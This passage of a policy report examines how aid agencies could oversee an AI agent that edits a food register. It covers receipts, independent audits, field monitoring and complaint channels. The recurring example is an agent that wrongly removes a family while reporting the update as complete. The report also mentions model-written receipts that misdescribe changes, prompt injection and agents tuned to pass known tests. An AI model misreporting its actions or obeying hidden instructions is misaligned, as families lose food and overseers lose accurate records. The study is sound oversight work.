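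This probably worked for three reasons. Officials had already produced a public record before the tallies reached the provincial office, and anyone could compare it with the final result without having to interpret either. The managers knew about the check in advance. Candidates also had something to lose, because a complaints commission could cancel votes. It threw out about 25% of the ballots in that election, and 30 seats changed hands. J-PAL's *Election Fraud and Government Legitimacy in Afghanistan*, a summary by a research centre that runs policy experiments, describes the method as likely to be more cost-effective than traditional election observation because camera phones are so common.

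To keep staff safe, Callen and Long ran the experiment only at polling centres in provincial capitals with the highest security rating, so the results may not apply to remote villages. Some tallies were missing or had been torn down before the team arrived. If cheats had removed them, the photographs would understate the fraud.

A photograph of the tally also cannot show that somebody stuffed the ballot box before the count. The American Prospect quotes an article in *Slate* reporting that candidates turned to other forms of cheating. But they do not seem to have moved the same fraud to nearby polling centres. Powerful candidates' votes at a polling centre fell by about seven more when another centre within a kilometre received a letter.

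### A receipt for each change

An AI agent could produce a similar record by sending a receipt for every change. In the district, the agent told the woman only that the update was complete. If it had sent her a receipt showing that it had changed the address and marked all six members of the household as departed, she could have seen the mistake that day instead of three weeks later. She would also have had a copy of the record outside the agency's control.

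The receipt should come from ordinary software that reads the register after the edit. If the agent's language model wrote the receipt, it might describe the change it was supposed to make instead of the one it made. The agency could also post the number of households registered in each village before and after every update. A monitor could then photograph the notice and compare the posted figures with the number served. The notice should omit names, since an armed group could use them to find people.

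This is an inference from the election, and nobody has tested it on an agent. It would work less well for people who cannot read or who share a phone. A payment receipt would have the same weakness as a payment log. Unlike the Afghan candidates, the agency might face no penalty if the numbers did not match.

### Checking the district's food register

The sources are more useful together. A monitor who interviewed people in the queue at the food distribution would never meet the woman, because her family is no longer on the list. The agency can find families like hers by checking its log for households that the agent removed or changed. A judge can then put the most suspicious cases first, and staff can phone some of the families before sending a monitor to others.

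Visits are expensive, so the monitor's route matters. Sagmeister and colleagues collected estimates of $2,000 to $4,000 for a single visit by an Afghan field monitor, and those prices are now at least ten years old. At that rate, separate trips to 149 households would cost between $298,000 and $596,000. If the monitor saw ten households on each trip, 15 trips would cover 150 of them for $30,000 to $60,000. But neighbours often share the same problems, so the monitor would learn less from 150 households in 15 villages than from 150 scattered across the district.

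At each house, the monitor should ask who lives there and what they received that month before showing them the register. People who see the official answer first may agree with it, especially if they think their food depends on it. The agency would also have to plan who asks the questions, because in some places a male monitor could not interview the woman whose message started the problem. Most of the monitoring organisations in the study found it difficult or impossible to send women into the field. The WFP addressed this in Afghanistan by letting female monitors travel with a male relative.

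The contract should also specify who receives the monitor's findings and how quickly the agency must respond. USAID's experience in Somalia suggests that a recommendation can easily be neglected if no one is responsible for handling it. For the woman's family, a reasonable rule would be to restore them to the list as soon as a monitor confirms that they still live there, and to investigate the agent afterwards.

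## Auditing agents where no law requires it

Putting one family back on the food list corrects only that family's record. Somebody has to audit the agent to learn why it removed them and how many other families it has removed. Proposals such as the EU's assume that an independent auditor can get access to a system and that somebody will pay for the work, but in the district no law provides for either.

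AI audits are rare across most of the world. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty from the past ten years, and only ten to fifteen under the strictest definition. Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and the Caribbean had no fully published audits. There are far more systems to audit, with 234 documented algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Britain had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024.

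The two counts do not give a true audit rate, because nobody knows how many of the 234 algorithms are still in use, and some of the audits tested commercial products instead of public systems. But the gap between the counts is so wide that a more careful comparison would probably still find a large one.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard would gain if funders began to require audits. They write for the nonprofit arm of Eticas, whose commercial arm sells audits, and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. They name the audits they found, so other researchers can check their count. Their claim that audits are cheap and useful is harder to check, because it rests mostly on Eticas's own work, some of it unpublished.

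### A model that scored 3.9 million children

Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a model that a Latin American government used to find children whose rights might be at risk. A confidentiality agreement prevents Galdon Clavell and Magaard from naming the country. The international institution that had funded the model prompted the audit, and the auditors got broad access to data.

The model scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables from sources such as the census, school records and criminal records. Each month it produced lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities, with a suggested alert for children in the top 5% of estimated risk.

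The model's headline score was an area under the ROC curve of 0.94. This means that, given one child who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, the model assigns the first child the higher risk 94% of the time. It does not mean that 94% of the alerts are right. The predicted outcome occurred for only about 3 in every 1,000 children, and the model detected 73% of those children at the alert threshold.

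These figures allow a rough estimate of how many alerts would be right. It assumes that the model flags the top 5% of all 3.9 million children and that the 73% applies at that threshold:

- Children with the outcome: 3,900,000 × 0.003 = 11,700
- Children flagged: 3,900,000 × 0.05 = 195,000
- Children with the outcome whom the model flags: 11,700 × 0.73 ≈ 8,500
- Share of flags that are right: 8,500 ÷ 195,000 ≈ 4%

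The model would therefore miss about 3,200 children and wrongly flag more than 186,000. The real number of alerts was smaller, because only the pilot municipalities received them, and the share of correct alerts there may have differed.

Like the automated judge of conversations, the model could still help staff decide where to look first. About 44 in every 1,000 flagged children would have the predicted outcome, compared with three in 1,000 overall. But caseworkers would need to know that most flags are wrong. Eticas recommended telling staff about the 73% instead of the 0.94. Knowing the 73% would alert them to missed children but not to false alarms, because a model that flagged every child would detect every case.

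The model also predicted whether children would enter a programme that separates them from their families, which was not what its users thought it predicted. Its developers had tested five possible outcomes and chosen this one because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious violations of their rights without entering such a programme, sometimes because it has no room or because their cases never reach the agency. Some of the children flagged "wrongly" may therefore have needed help.

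An aid agency could make a similar mistake with an AI agent. If the agency in the district judged its agent by the share of requests completed, it would count the woman's message as a success, because the agent replied that her update was complete.

The model was also built with little data on some groups of children. The developers left 16- and 17-year-olds out of its training and testing, but the model still scored them. It rated children with national citizenship as high-risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, probably in part because many migrant children had no national identity number and so appeared less often in the data. The developers also excluded indigenous status from the model, but indigenous children still received higher scores than others, and the exclusion made this difference harder to monitor.

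Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether anyone acted on the findings. Eticas later audited a national job-matching system with more than 25,000 registered job seekers, and that audit also remains unpublished.

### A hospital audit and thirteen lighter assessments

Eticas published its audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. By 2021 the system had analysed more than 8.6 million patient visits. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura Auditoria algorítmica* (2021) gives the full results.

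The system predicted that 31.2% of men and 26.2% of women would die, but only 17.4% of men and 12.3% of women did. The auditors thought this overprediction might be deliberate, since it reduces the chance of missing a patient in danger. But when the system predicted the death of a patient aged 18 to 39, it was right 67.9% of the time for men and only 39.3% for women. It also underestimated risk most often for women of that age. The auditors advised the system's managers to warn hospital staff about this.

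The audit used 2,874 records that the developer supplied from one hospital. Only about 360 of the patients were aged 18 to 39, so the figures for young women are less precise than they look. They may also not hold at other hospitals, because each hospital's doctors choose the threshold for a high-risk alert and the company retrains the model for hospitals with enough past data. The audit tested version 1.0, which dated from 2017.

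Galdon Clavell and Magaard take the audit as proof that such audits are possible in the region if a funder wants them. But it shows this only for cases where the developer is willing. The Inter-American Development Bank describes Laura's makers as partners in its AI initiative who joined the audit voluntarily.

Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas also carried out thirteen lighter assessments in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia Pacific with GIZ, Germany's development agency. The systems included landslide warnings in Rwanda and a chatbot for government services in Kenya. Developers shared documents, code and data. Many problems were easy to fix because most systems were at an early stage. For a Ugandan system that estimates coffee yields, the advice included anonymizing farmers' records before releasing any data.

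The assessment that came closest to covering an agent was of a platform that gives farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Its developers had checked answers against test questions and arranged human review of sensitive topics. But they had no structured defence against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads, and no plan for incidents involving AI. Several organisations supplied the data, models and services, so the assessors also asked who would be responsible for errors and updates once the advice reached a farmer.

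Developers who followed the recommendations got no certificate, extra funding or advantage in winning contracts. Whether a team acted on the assessments depended on its commitment and resources. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not count these assessments as audits.

### The audit that Amnesty could not finish

The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to help decide who can receive welfare. The system compares names, addresses and other details across government databases to work out which records belong to the same person. Maher Bee could not get subsidised grain because the system had wrongly recorded her family as owning a car, according to an investigation published by Al Jazeera with the Pulitzer Center. A senior Telangana official replied that the earlier in-person checks had been opaque and had led to corruption, and that the new system was transparent and accountable.

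Amnesty International (2024) spent a year trying to audit Samagra Vedika. Public agencies had refused requests for information about the system because a private company, Posidex, owned the technology. Amnesty therefore planned to buy access to EntityMatch, the general product on which the system is based, and run invented records through it. But access cost too much, and researchers who buy such software may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The Pulitzer Center recounts that a reporter on the Al Jazeera investigation won an appeal for official files but never received them. Rights organisations have also called on the state to audit the system and disclose how it works, according to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop illegal unified card plan*.

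Amnesty's plan would have had limits even with access, because EntityMatch is not identical to the system Telangana runs. For example, the state could have chosen different settings for how closely two records must match. A loose setting wrongly treats more people as duplicates or car owners, while a strict one misses more real duplicates. An auditor who tested only the general product might not learn which kind of error the state had chosen to risk.

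Telangana's government was strong enough to allow an audit, since it ran a system covering some 30 million people and was able to keep outsiders away from it. Building a stronger state would therefore not guarantee auditors access unless they also had a right to it or a contract that the deployer wanted to keep.

### What an audit of an agent needs

None of these evaluations examined an AI agent. The methods would still help, but an auditor would have to examine more, because an agent takes actions as well as producing scores or answers. What follows is inference from the older audits and from how agents work.

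The auditor should first find out what the agent can change. A written list of permissions is not enough, because some limits may exist only in the agent's instructions. If the agent is merely told never to remove a household, a confusing or malicious message might still lead it to do so, unless the register itself rejects such edits. The auditor can test these limits on a copy of the register by asking the agent to do things it should refuse, such as removing a neighbour's household. Prompt injection matters more here than in a farming chatbot, because a successful attack could take away someone's food.

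The agent's logs may be incomplete, so the auditor could also have the agent make a known set of changes and check that each one appears in the logs.

Speakers of the local languages should write the test messages, using the spellings and mixtures of languages that families use on their phones. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe three academic audits of commercial face and speech recognition in India. All three found that services that did well on Western tests did much worse on Indian faces and voices.

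A small number of tests can reveal a serious fault. If the agent mishandles 5% of messages about an absent relative, 59 test messages give a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Comparing languages takes more messages. If the true error rate is 5% in one language and 15% in another, about 140 messages in each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Someone would have to write several hundred realistic messages, but the agency could reuse them.

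An update to the model, the instructions or the connected software can change how an agent behaves, so the audit report should list the versions and permissions that the auditor tested. After any change, the agency could run the same test messages again and compare the results. The auditor should keep some messages secret so that nobody can adjust the agent to pass the known ones without fixing the underlying fault.

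### Whether funders can require audits

Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame the shortage of audits on a lack of demand. They argue that if someone with power over AI projects required audits and paid for them, more people would learn to do the work. They think the foundations and development agencies that fund much of the AI in poorer countries are best placed to do this, because a funder can make audits a condition of its next grant without waiting for a law.

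Regulators could take a long time to act. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found independent oversight bodies in only 28 of 135 countries. Where governments had a framework covering one of the index's policy areas, it was binding in 22% of cases in the Global South, compared with 58% in the North. Even binding rules may not produce many audits. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring algorithms, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of the employers covered have published one.

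Funders have already shown that they can secure access for auditors. Every evaluation that Eticas describes from its own work took place because a development bank, aid agency or UN programme chose to pay for it. There are also precedents in other fields. For example, in 2003 a group of banks began requiring borrowers to assess the environmental and social effects of their projects, and a profession of assessors developed to do this work.

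But few funders have used this power on AI. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that dedicated funding for AI in development totals $350 million to $600 million a year, mostly from about a dozen institutions. They know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its funding.

One likely reason is that funders want good news. An audit that finds serious faults embarrasses both the system's funder and the organisation that runs it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe two audits in detail, and only the more alarming one, of the child-welfare model, stayed secret. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but some funders admit the problem. In a foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, writes that the field is "slower to fund the work that binds power to responsibility". His foundation has committed $73.5 million to AI projects and is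 among those that Galdon Clavell and Magaard criticise for not requiring evaluation.

People who do critical work on AI report the same preference. Disha Verma, a researcher in India, told the civil society alliance CIVICUS that money is plentiful for those who want to work with AI companies or on safety rules, but not available to those who ask whether a service needs AI at all. The conflict of interest is greater when an AI provider is also a funder. In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that includes grants, technical support and credits for using Anthropic's models. If such a grant paid for an audit, Anthropic would be helping to pay for scrutiny of its own product.

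Money is another difficulty, because aid budgets can fall suddenly and checks on a programme may end when the programme does, as they did when the US government cancelled its projects in Afghanistan in 2025. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call their engagements inexpensive but give no prices. They attribute the low cost partly to experience from several hundred earlier audits and assessments, which a new local auditor would not have. One respondent to CIVICUS's survey reported a severe shortage of people in Nigeria who can audit AI systems. Demand for audits might eventually produce more auditors, but a grant condition requiring audits could take effect years before there are enough people to do them.

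Smaller organisations could use the assessment method that Eticas and GIZ have openly published, and agencies running similar agents could split the cost of one set of test messages. Each agency would still have to test its own permissions and records.

The largest gap is in systems that no outside funder pays for. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion from 2024 to 2028, an average of $850 million a year, more than the estimated worldwide total for AI in development. Much of that money may go to research and equipment, but the comparison suggests national governments control a lot of AI that donors do not. Galdon Clavell and Magaard reply that governments can put the same conditions into their own budgets and contracts. But a government that wants to keep a system secret has little reason to impose them.

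Grant conditions would also not cover the field officer's private tool for tidying spreadsheets, a contractor's agent running on an open-weight model, or any AI an armed group uses. Funders are likely to have the most influence in places like the district, where outside money pays for the main services, but even there their conditions would cover only part of the AI in use.

Some of the other audits in the count did not depend on a funder's permission. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires used a published description of a system for predicting teenage pregnancy in the Argentine province of Salta to reconstruct how it worked, and found contaminated training data. In the city of Buenos Aires, campaigners challenged in court a facial recognition system meant to find fugitives. Court-ordered examinations found that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were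 not on the fugitive list, and a court declared the system unconstitutional. LibTech India analysed tens of millions of wage payments to study delays in a public employment scheme, without examining the software. Auditors can therefore use courts and public records in place of a funder's leverage, but the district may have neither.

### Roads in Indonesia and factories in Gujarat

An experiment in Indonesia offers stronger evidence that audits can change behaviour. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages that were about to build roads with money from a national programme. A village normally had a 4% chance of an audit by the state's development audit agency. Olken randomly chose areas where every study village would be audited, and told those villages before building began.

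Engineers dug samples from the finished roads, and surveyors checked local prices and workers' wages, to estimate what each road had actually cost. Olken counted the gap between that estimate and what the village claimed to have spent as missing money. The missing share was 27.7% of spending in villages with the normal chance of an audit and 19.2% in villages certain to be audited. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain, because one way of analysing the road data reduces the difference from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8, and a difference that small could be due to chance. On a broader measure that includes structures such as culverts and retaining walls, the difference stayed at about nine points.

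The expectation of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audits themselves. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and the effect was no greater in villages that had also been audited during construction.

The auditors rarely caught anyone stealing. They reported a problem in 90% of villages, but usually a procedural one, such as a missing receipt, and prosecutions were rare. But the auditors read their findings aloud at public meetings, and the audits had the strongest effect where the village head would soon face an election. Officials also gave more of the jobs to relatives, a practice the auditors did not check. An aid agency might likewise improve the parts of an AI agent that it expects the auditor to test and neglect the rest.

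Each audit cost about $500 and left villages on average $245 better off after all costs, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. Villages gained even though many people considered the audit agency corrupt. But the audit agency had trained staff, legal authority and safe access to the villages, and the officials it audited had reason to fear voters. The district has none of these advantages. A funder there could copy the certainty of the audit and the public reading of results, but it would have to find another reason for the agency to care about the results.

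Who pays the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a study done with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Some audits cost less than collecting the readings would have. When independent teams repeated a sample of the measurements, they found that 29% of audits had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit.

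For half of the 473 factories in the study, the researchers changed the audits in four ways. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, had other teams recheck a fifth of the readings, and in the second year tied pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and these factories cut their pollution. The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most. It also depended on a regulator that punished serious violations, so honest reports had consequences.

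The result is a good reason not to let deployers of AI agents choose their own auditors. The funder could appoint an auditor from a shared list and pay a second one to repeat some of the tests. But a funder that wants good news could pressure an auditor just as a factory can. If several funders paid into a common fund, each would have less control over any one report.

### An audit of the district's agent

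The procedure below combines these lessons for the agent that edits the food register. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Agree on the scope before signing the grant. The auditor should start with actions that can cost a family its food, such as removing a household or closing an account, and spend less time on questions about opening hours. The scope should include the staff who handle the agent's mistakes, because a good warning is useless if nobody acts on it.
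2. Write access into the grant and into the agency's contracts with its suppliers. The auditor needs a test copy of the agent and register, the agent's instructions and permissions, and its action logs. Without matching clauses in the suppliers' contracts, a software company could refuse access on grounds of ownership, as happened in Telangana. Government contracts can carry the same terms. In Chile, the university laboratory GobLab made public procurement the starting point of its work on ethical algorithms, according to Índice Latam's *Ethical algorithms*.
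3. Set the pass marks, then run the tests. The funder, the agency and people who know the families should decide beforehand how many errors are acceptable for each kind of request. For removing a household without human approval, the answer might be none.
4. Agree on publication before anyone knows the results. The contract could require the auditor to publish after 60 days, with time for the agency to correct factual errors but no power to block the report. An independent reviewer could remove names, server locations and anything else that would help an armed group. Someone should also explain the findings aloud in the villages, as the Indonesian auditors did.
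5. Follow up. The contract should name the person who must fix each fault and set a date for the auditor to test it again. Any update that changes what the agent can do should trigger new tests. The funder could hold back part of the grant until the agency has done the work.

Medical research gives some reason to agree early on how audit results will be published. In 2005, journal editors began requiring researchers to register trials in advance if they wanted to publish the results. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a study of large, publicly funded heart trials in which the share reporting a positive result fell from 57% before registration to 8% afterwards. Other changes in research may have contributed, but the drop is consistent with researchers having chosen which results to emphasise before registration was required.

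Outsiders can still investigate if nobody can secure access. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025) is a guide to examining public-sector systems. The Reuters Institute's *How journalists can hold algorithms accountable in India* advises journalists to begin with the people affected, compare the rules with what happens, and then look for contracts and technical documents. In the district, an investigator could collect messages and receipts from families who had reported an absent relative and find out how many later lost their rations. A high number would be good evidence of a fault, but without the logs the investigator could not tell whether the agent, a clerk or the payment system had caused it.

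## Complaints and monitoring by the people affected

Where inspectors cannot travel, often only the people who use a service can report that it has failed. Long before an auditor or outside monitor would have reached her village, the woman in the district knew that her family's food had stopped. In safer places, aid workers also hear about problems by chance, over tea or on a routine visit. In ALNAP's *Are you really listening?*, researchers from the Secure Access in Volatile Environments programme argue that other feedback channels matter more where such casual meetings are impossible.

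Proposals such as the EU's assume that people can complain safely and get a hearing. In the district, neither is certain.

### Four steps from harm to remedy

A person whom an agent has harmed has to notice that the agent caused the harm, dare to report it, reach someone with the power to act, and get a remedy. Suppose that half of the people who arrive at each step get past it. Of 100 people harmed, 50 notice, 25 report it, 12 or 13 reach someone with power, and about 6 get a remedy:

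100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25

The figure of one half at each step is invented, but it shows how quickly the losses compound. Making one step perfect, say by opening an excellent complaints office, would only raise the number of people who get a remedy from 6 in 100 to 12 or 13. For half of the people harmed to get a remedy, about 84% of those who reach each step would have to get past it.

When one step is much worse than the others, it deserves most of the effort. If only 10% of people dare to report a harm and 80% get past each of the three other steps, about 5 in 100 get a remedy. Doubling the share who dare to report would raise that to about 10, while making one of the other steps perfect would raise it only to about 6.

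AI makes the first step harder, because the woman cannot see that software removed her name from the list. She could still complain about the missing food, and a clerk might put her back on the list without learning about the agent, which would go on removing other families. Whoever takes complaints should look up each missing household in the agent's log, so that the family only has to report that the food didn't come.

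Complaints are also less likely to reveal an agent's mistakes when those mistakes benefit people. A family that receives double food aid because the agent registered it twice has little reason to report the error.

But an AI agent tends to repeat a fault, so one successful complaint can lead to a remedy for everyone affected. If the agent has wrongly removed 30 families and each has a 6.25% chance of getting a remedy, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9375³⁰, or about 86%. The agency could then search the log for similar edits and restore the other families too. The 86% figure assumes that the families' chances are independent. If all 30 fear the same commander, perhaps none will complain.

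### Hotlines and fear in insecure areas

The research programme surveyed 3,313 people in four countries and asked whether aid agencies had consulted them about the aid they received. The share who said yes was 35% in Afghanistan, 15% in Syria, 7% in South Sudan and 4% in Somalia (Ruppert, Sagmeister and Steets, 2016, *Listening to communities in insecure environments*).

Somalia came last even though it had the most formal complaints systems. Eight of the 14 agencies studied there had hotlines, and four of those eight recorded fewer than 30 calls a month. People said the phone numbers were often out of date and that nobody answered. Few agencies in Afghanistan had formal systems, but most international charities there hired field staff from the area, who could talk to residents on their visits.

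The country figures are not strictly comparable. *Eyes and Ears on the Ground* (Steets, Sagmeister and Ruppert, 2016) reports that the survey used automated phone calls in three of the countries, which missed people without phones, and face-to-face interviews in Syria. People who have a hotline number may also not count that as being consulted. The survey is ten years old and did not ask about AI, but it still gives good reason to doubt that a complaints button in an agent's messaging app is enough.

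Many people in Syria and Afghanistan told the researchers that they could not report corrupt field staff or local leaders when those same staff or leaders collected the complaints. After one Syrian criticised the local council for favouritism in handing out aid, the council cut off that person's aid with excuses such as "your name is not on the list". An AI agent that edits the list could make such retaliation easier to hide, because officials could blame the software.

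Agencies received few reports of corruption through their feedback systems, which they had hoped would uncover it. People often asked why an agency had left out their household. This is mildly encouraging for the oversight of AI agents, because a family can ask about a missing name without accusing anyone. However, staff may treat the question as routine. An aid worker in Somalia complained that 95% of complaints were about daily operations, such as lost ration cards, and did not reveal "the real issues of aid diversion". Complaints caused by an agent's fault could easily be among that 95%, and staff who fixed each case separately would miss the pattern.

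Some people had no channel for complaints. The agencies in the study relied heavily on elders, council members and other local leaders, and none systematically consulted people who received no aid. The woman became one of these people when the agent removed her household from the register. The researchers also had trouble reaching women in Afghanistan. Their first round of consultations there included only men, and a later round added four women, so the study provides little evidence about what would make an Afghan woman willing to complain.

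### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

Families can also monitor a service together instead of complaining one by one. Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson tested this in *Power to the People* (2009), a study of 50 rural clinics in Uganda. In 25 randomly chosen communities, residents and clinic staff received a report card on the clinic's performance, discussed it and agreed on a plan to improve care.

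After a year, deaths among children under five were 26% lower than in the other communities, and the clinics treated 20% more outpatients. Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017), in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring*, found that child deaths were still 23% lower more than four years after the programme began, despite minimal follow-up. Donato and Garcia Mosqueira (2018), in *Information Improves Provider Behaviour*, re-analysed the original data and found that the programme had changed staff behaviour and clinic use, but they had reservations about other results.

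Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues also tested a cheaper version in another 25 communities, 13 of which held the meetings without report cards. This had little effect on care or health after two years, though the trial was too small to rule out a moderate fall in child deaths. The report cards seem to have mattered because they changed what communities planned at the meetings. Communities with report cards concentrated on problems that staff and patients could fix, such as absent staff, opening hours and waiting times, while those without them mostly asked for things that outsiders would have to provide, such as more money from the authorities.

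A larger trial, begun in 2014, had much less encouraging results. *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2026) describes a programme modelled closely on the first one. The trial covered 187 clinics and 7,288 households in 16 Ugandan districts. Each report card compared the clinic's results with the district average. Facilitators met residents and staff separately, brought them together to agree on a "social contract", and came back every six months to check progress.

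Twenty months later, the programme had no measurable effect on child deaths or clinic use, and residents monitored staff no more than people elsewhere did. Quality of care rose by 0.07 standard deviations and patient satisfaction by 0.08, both less than half of the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a weak effect. The clinics were also somewhat less likely to run out of important drugs.

One likely reason for the difference is that Ugandan children had become much healthier. The national death rate before age five was 117 per 1,000 when the first trial began and 59 when the second did. Bringing more sick children to a clinic saves more lives when more of them are dying. A similar programme in Sierra Leone, where the rate was 145, also reduced child deaths, while programmes in Tanzania and Indonesia, with rates of 59 and 28, did not improve clinic use or care. Raffler and colleagues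 also found that child deaths fell in the parts of their trial that had the highest rates at the start. But there are only a few such trials, and they differed in other ways too.

Raffler and colleagues offer further reasons for the weak results. Residents had no way to punish a nurse who stayed at home, so they had little reason to spend time checking. Staff could blame the government for missing drugs or money, which was plausible because everyone knew the state was weak. Fewer than 20% of households had heard of the meetings.

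These reasons do less to explain why the first programme worked so well. In that programme, the committees that linked residents to their clinics also could not discipline staff, and meetings drew people from only about 6% of households. The first trial was also much smaller, so chance could have exaggerated its effect.

In the second trial, the gain in quality of care was nearly twice as large at clinics where government health officials attended the meetings. The officials chose which meetings to attend, so those clinics may have differed from the rest. Still, staff would plausibly pay more attention to people who can discipline them.

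Residents who monitor an AI agent will probably need both figures and someone with power at their meetings. In the district, each village could receive a monthly report card showing how many households the agent had removed from the food programme, how many had complained and how many the agency had restored, alongside the district averages. Without these figures, residents at a meeting about the programme might well ask for more food instead, which would be reasonable but wouldn't help anyone find the fault.

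Staff who can change the agent's instructions or permissions would also have to attend. A nurse who feels watched can start coming to work on time, but an agent will behave the same way after the meeting unless somebody makes such a change, and the agency's local staff may not be able to. They could blame the provider, much as a nurse could blame the ministry, and the families would need someone to check the log to find out who was right.

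Monitoring an agent may be harder than monitoring a nurse, because families cannot see an agent's edit to a register the way patients can see that a clinic is closed. If the pattern in child deaths carries over to agents, monitoring would help most while the agent is still making many serious mistakes.

### Local organisations as intermediaries

A local organisation could check the records on the families' behalf. *The Illusion of Governance* (2026), published by Forus, an international network of civil society groups, describes groups doing similar work in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Aid there often depends on registration and identity checks that displaced people have little power to question. According to CNONGD, Forus's Congolese member, people whom these systems fail rarely get help through official channels. They often turn to local groups, which give legal guidance, document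 grievances and press for action.

The Forus account does not mention AI agents or give the number of cases the groups take up or win. It refers to a displaced woman whom a system found ineligible because it could not read her face, but gives no details. Forus also has an interest in promoting its members' work.

But such groups could help with the steps where families are weakest. A frightened family might be more willing to talk to a group it knows than to call the agency. The group could then take 30 similar cases to the capital at once, which would be harder to dismiss as one family's bad luck. Its records might also support a lawsuit abroad.

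Lack of skills is one obstacle. Monitoring specialists in Steets and colleagues' survey ranked their local partners' weak monitoring capacity among the main barriers to better work. National organisations rated their own monitoring more highly, and 75% were largely satisfied with it. A group helping families would need to compare a family's message with the change in the register, but would not need to understand language models. A caseworker could learn to make this comparison if the agency shared the records.

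Money and safety may be harder to provide. Steets and colleagues heard that monitoring units were the first to suffer when funding fell. In South Sudan, local and regional staff faced greater danger than international staff. Raffler and colleagues write that legal restrictions and the constant possibility of government sanctions stifle charities in Uganda.

Local groups may also depend on the agency they are supposed to question. In Ruppert and colleagues' study, seven of the 13 international agencies working in Syria from Turkey relied entirely on their local partners to collect and answer feedback. If the group that hands out food also takes the complaints about it, people have to complain to the group they are complaining about. A funder could avoid this by paying a different group directly to handle complaints, under a grant the agency cannot cancel.

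### Simulated refugees

Some researchers have tried simulating people in dangerous places because talking to them is slow and expensive. *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) describes two AI personas that a United Nations University team created. "Ask Amina" represents a refugee in Chad's Metche camp, and "Ask Abdalla" represents a fighter in the Rapid Support Forces, an armed group in Sudan. An AI system assembled the material that each persona uses to answer questions.

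The team compared Amina's answers with real survey data on nutrition, refugee assistance and conflict. Amina answered 80% of the questions correctly, although the questions had not been in the training data. In simulated negotiations, Abdalla used tactics that resembled those of known armed group leaders, which could help train diplomats. Albrecht also notes that in real interviews, interpreters can distort answers and people may mislead aid workers who seem to control their access to food.

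Aid workers and mediators who saw the AI personas at a workshop were uneasy. One asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real refugees can tell their own stories. Others worried that the personas would play down real suffering or distance decision-makers from the people affected.

The objection is especially strong for complaints. Amina's answers might predict how refugees usually respond to a survey, but they cannot reveal that last week's software update removed a particular household from a register. A funder could ask about the food programme, hear nothing about missing rations and conclude that all was well. Vinck and Pham (2026), in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, warn that such systems can "create an appearance of participation" without real consultation, in which people can disagree and correct an institution's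 assumptions.

The personas are meant to prepare staff for real conversations, and Albrecht does not suggest replacing refugees with them. The research recommends giving the communities portrayed the right to approve, change or reject the personas. Staff could reasonably use one to practise taking a complaint from a frightened caller.

An agency that uses AI to sort complaints could miss the ones people were most afraid to make. In Vinck and Pham's tests, language models handled plain statements about hunger or shelter reasonably well but did worse when fear, stigma or culture shaped what people said.

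### A complaints channel for the district

The research supports four rules for a channel in the district, though nobody has tested them together on an AI agent.

1. **Someone other than the deployer should run it.** People told Ruppert and colleagues that they wanted to speak to someone with no part in delivering the aid, preferably in person. Kenya has a shared web platform, managed by Transparency International, that refers complaints to the right agency. A joint project in Nepal after the 2015 earthquake had a team of six and cost about $300,000 for its first three months, so several agencies might share the expense. The channel should include a phone line and face-to-face visits, because some families have no phone and others cannot read.
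2. **A person must be able to reverse the agent's decision.** Vinck and Pham argue that no AI system should determine who gets aid unless people can appeal and a human has clear authority to overrule it. The reviewer also needs the agent's records and enough knowledge to understand its limits. In the district, the reviewer should be able to restore a household's food while the investigation continues. If the family turns out to have left, the agency loses a few rations, but if it is still there, waiting means going hungry.
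3. **People should be able to complain without the agency learning who they are.** A general warning about the agent can be fully anonymous, but the agency cannot restore a household that it cannot identify. The organisation running the channel could send the agency 20 households to recheck, with the woman's among them, so that staff would correct her record without knowing who had complained. This would offer less protection in a small village where everyone knows whose food has stopped.
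4. **The channel should publish how long replies take.** Communities in all three countries that Ruppert and colleagues studied said that they almost never heard back. That is a reason to reply promptly, and publishing the times is an inference about how to make it happen. The deadline should fall before the next food distribution. Staff could meet it by sending empty replies, so the channel should also publish how many decisions the reviewer reversed.

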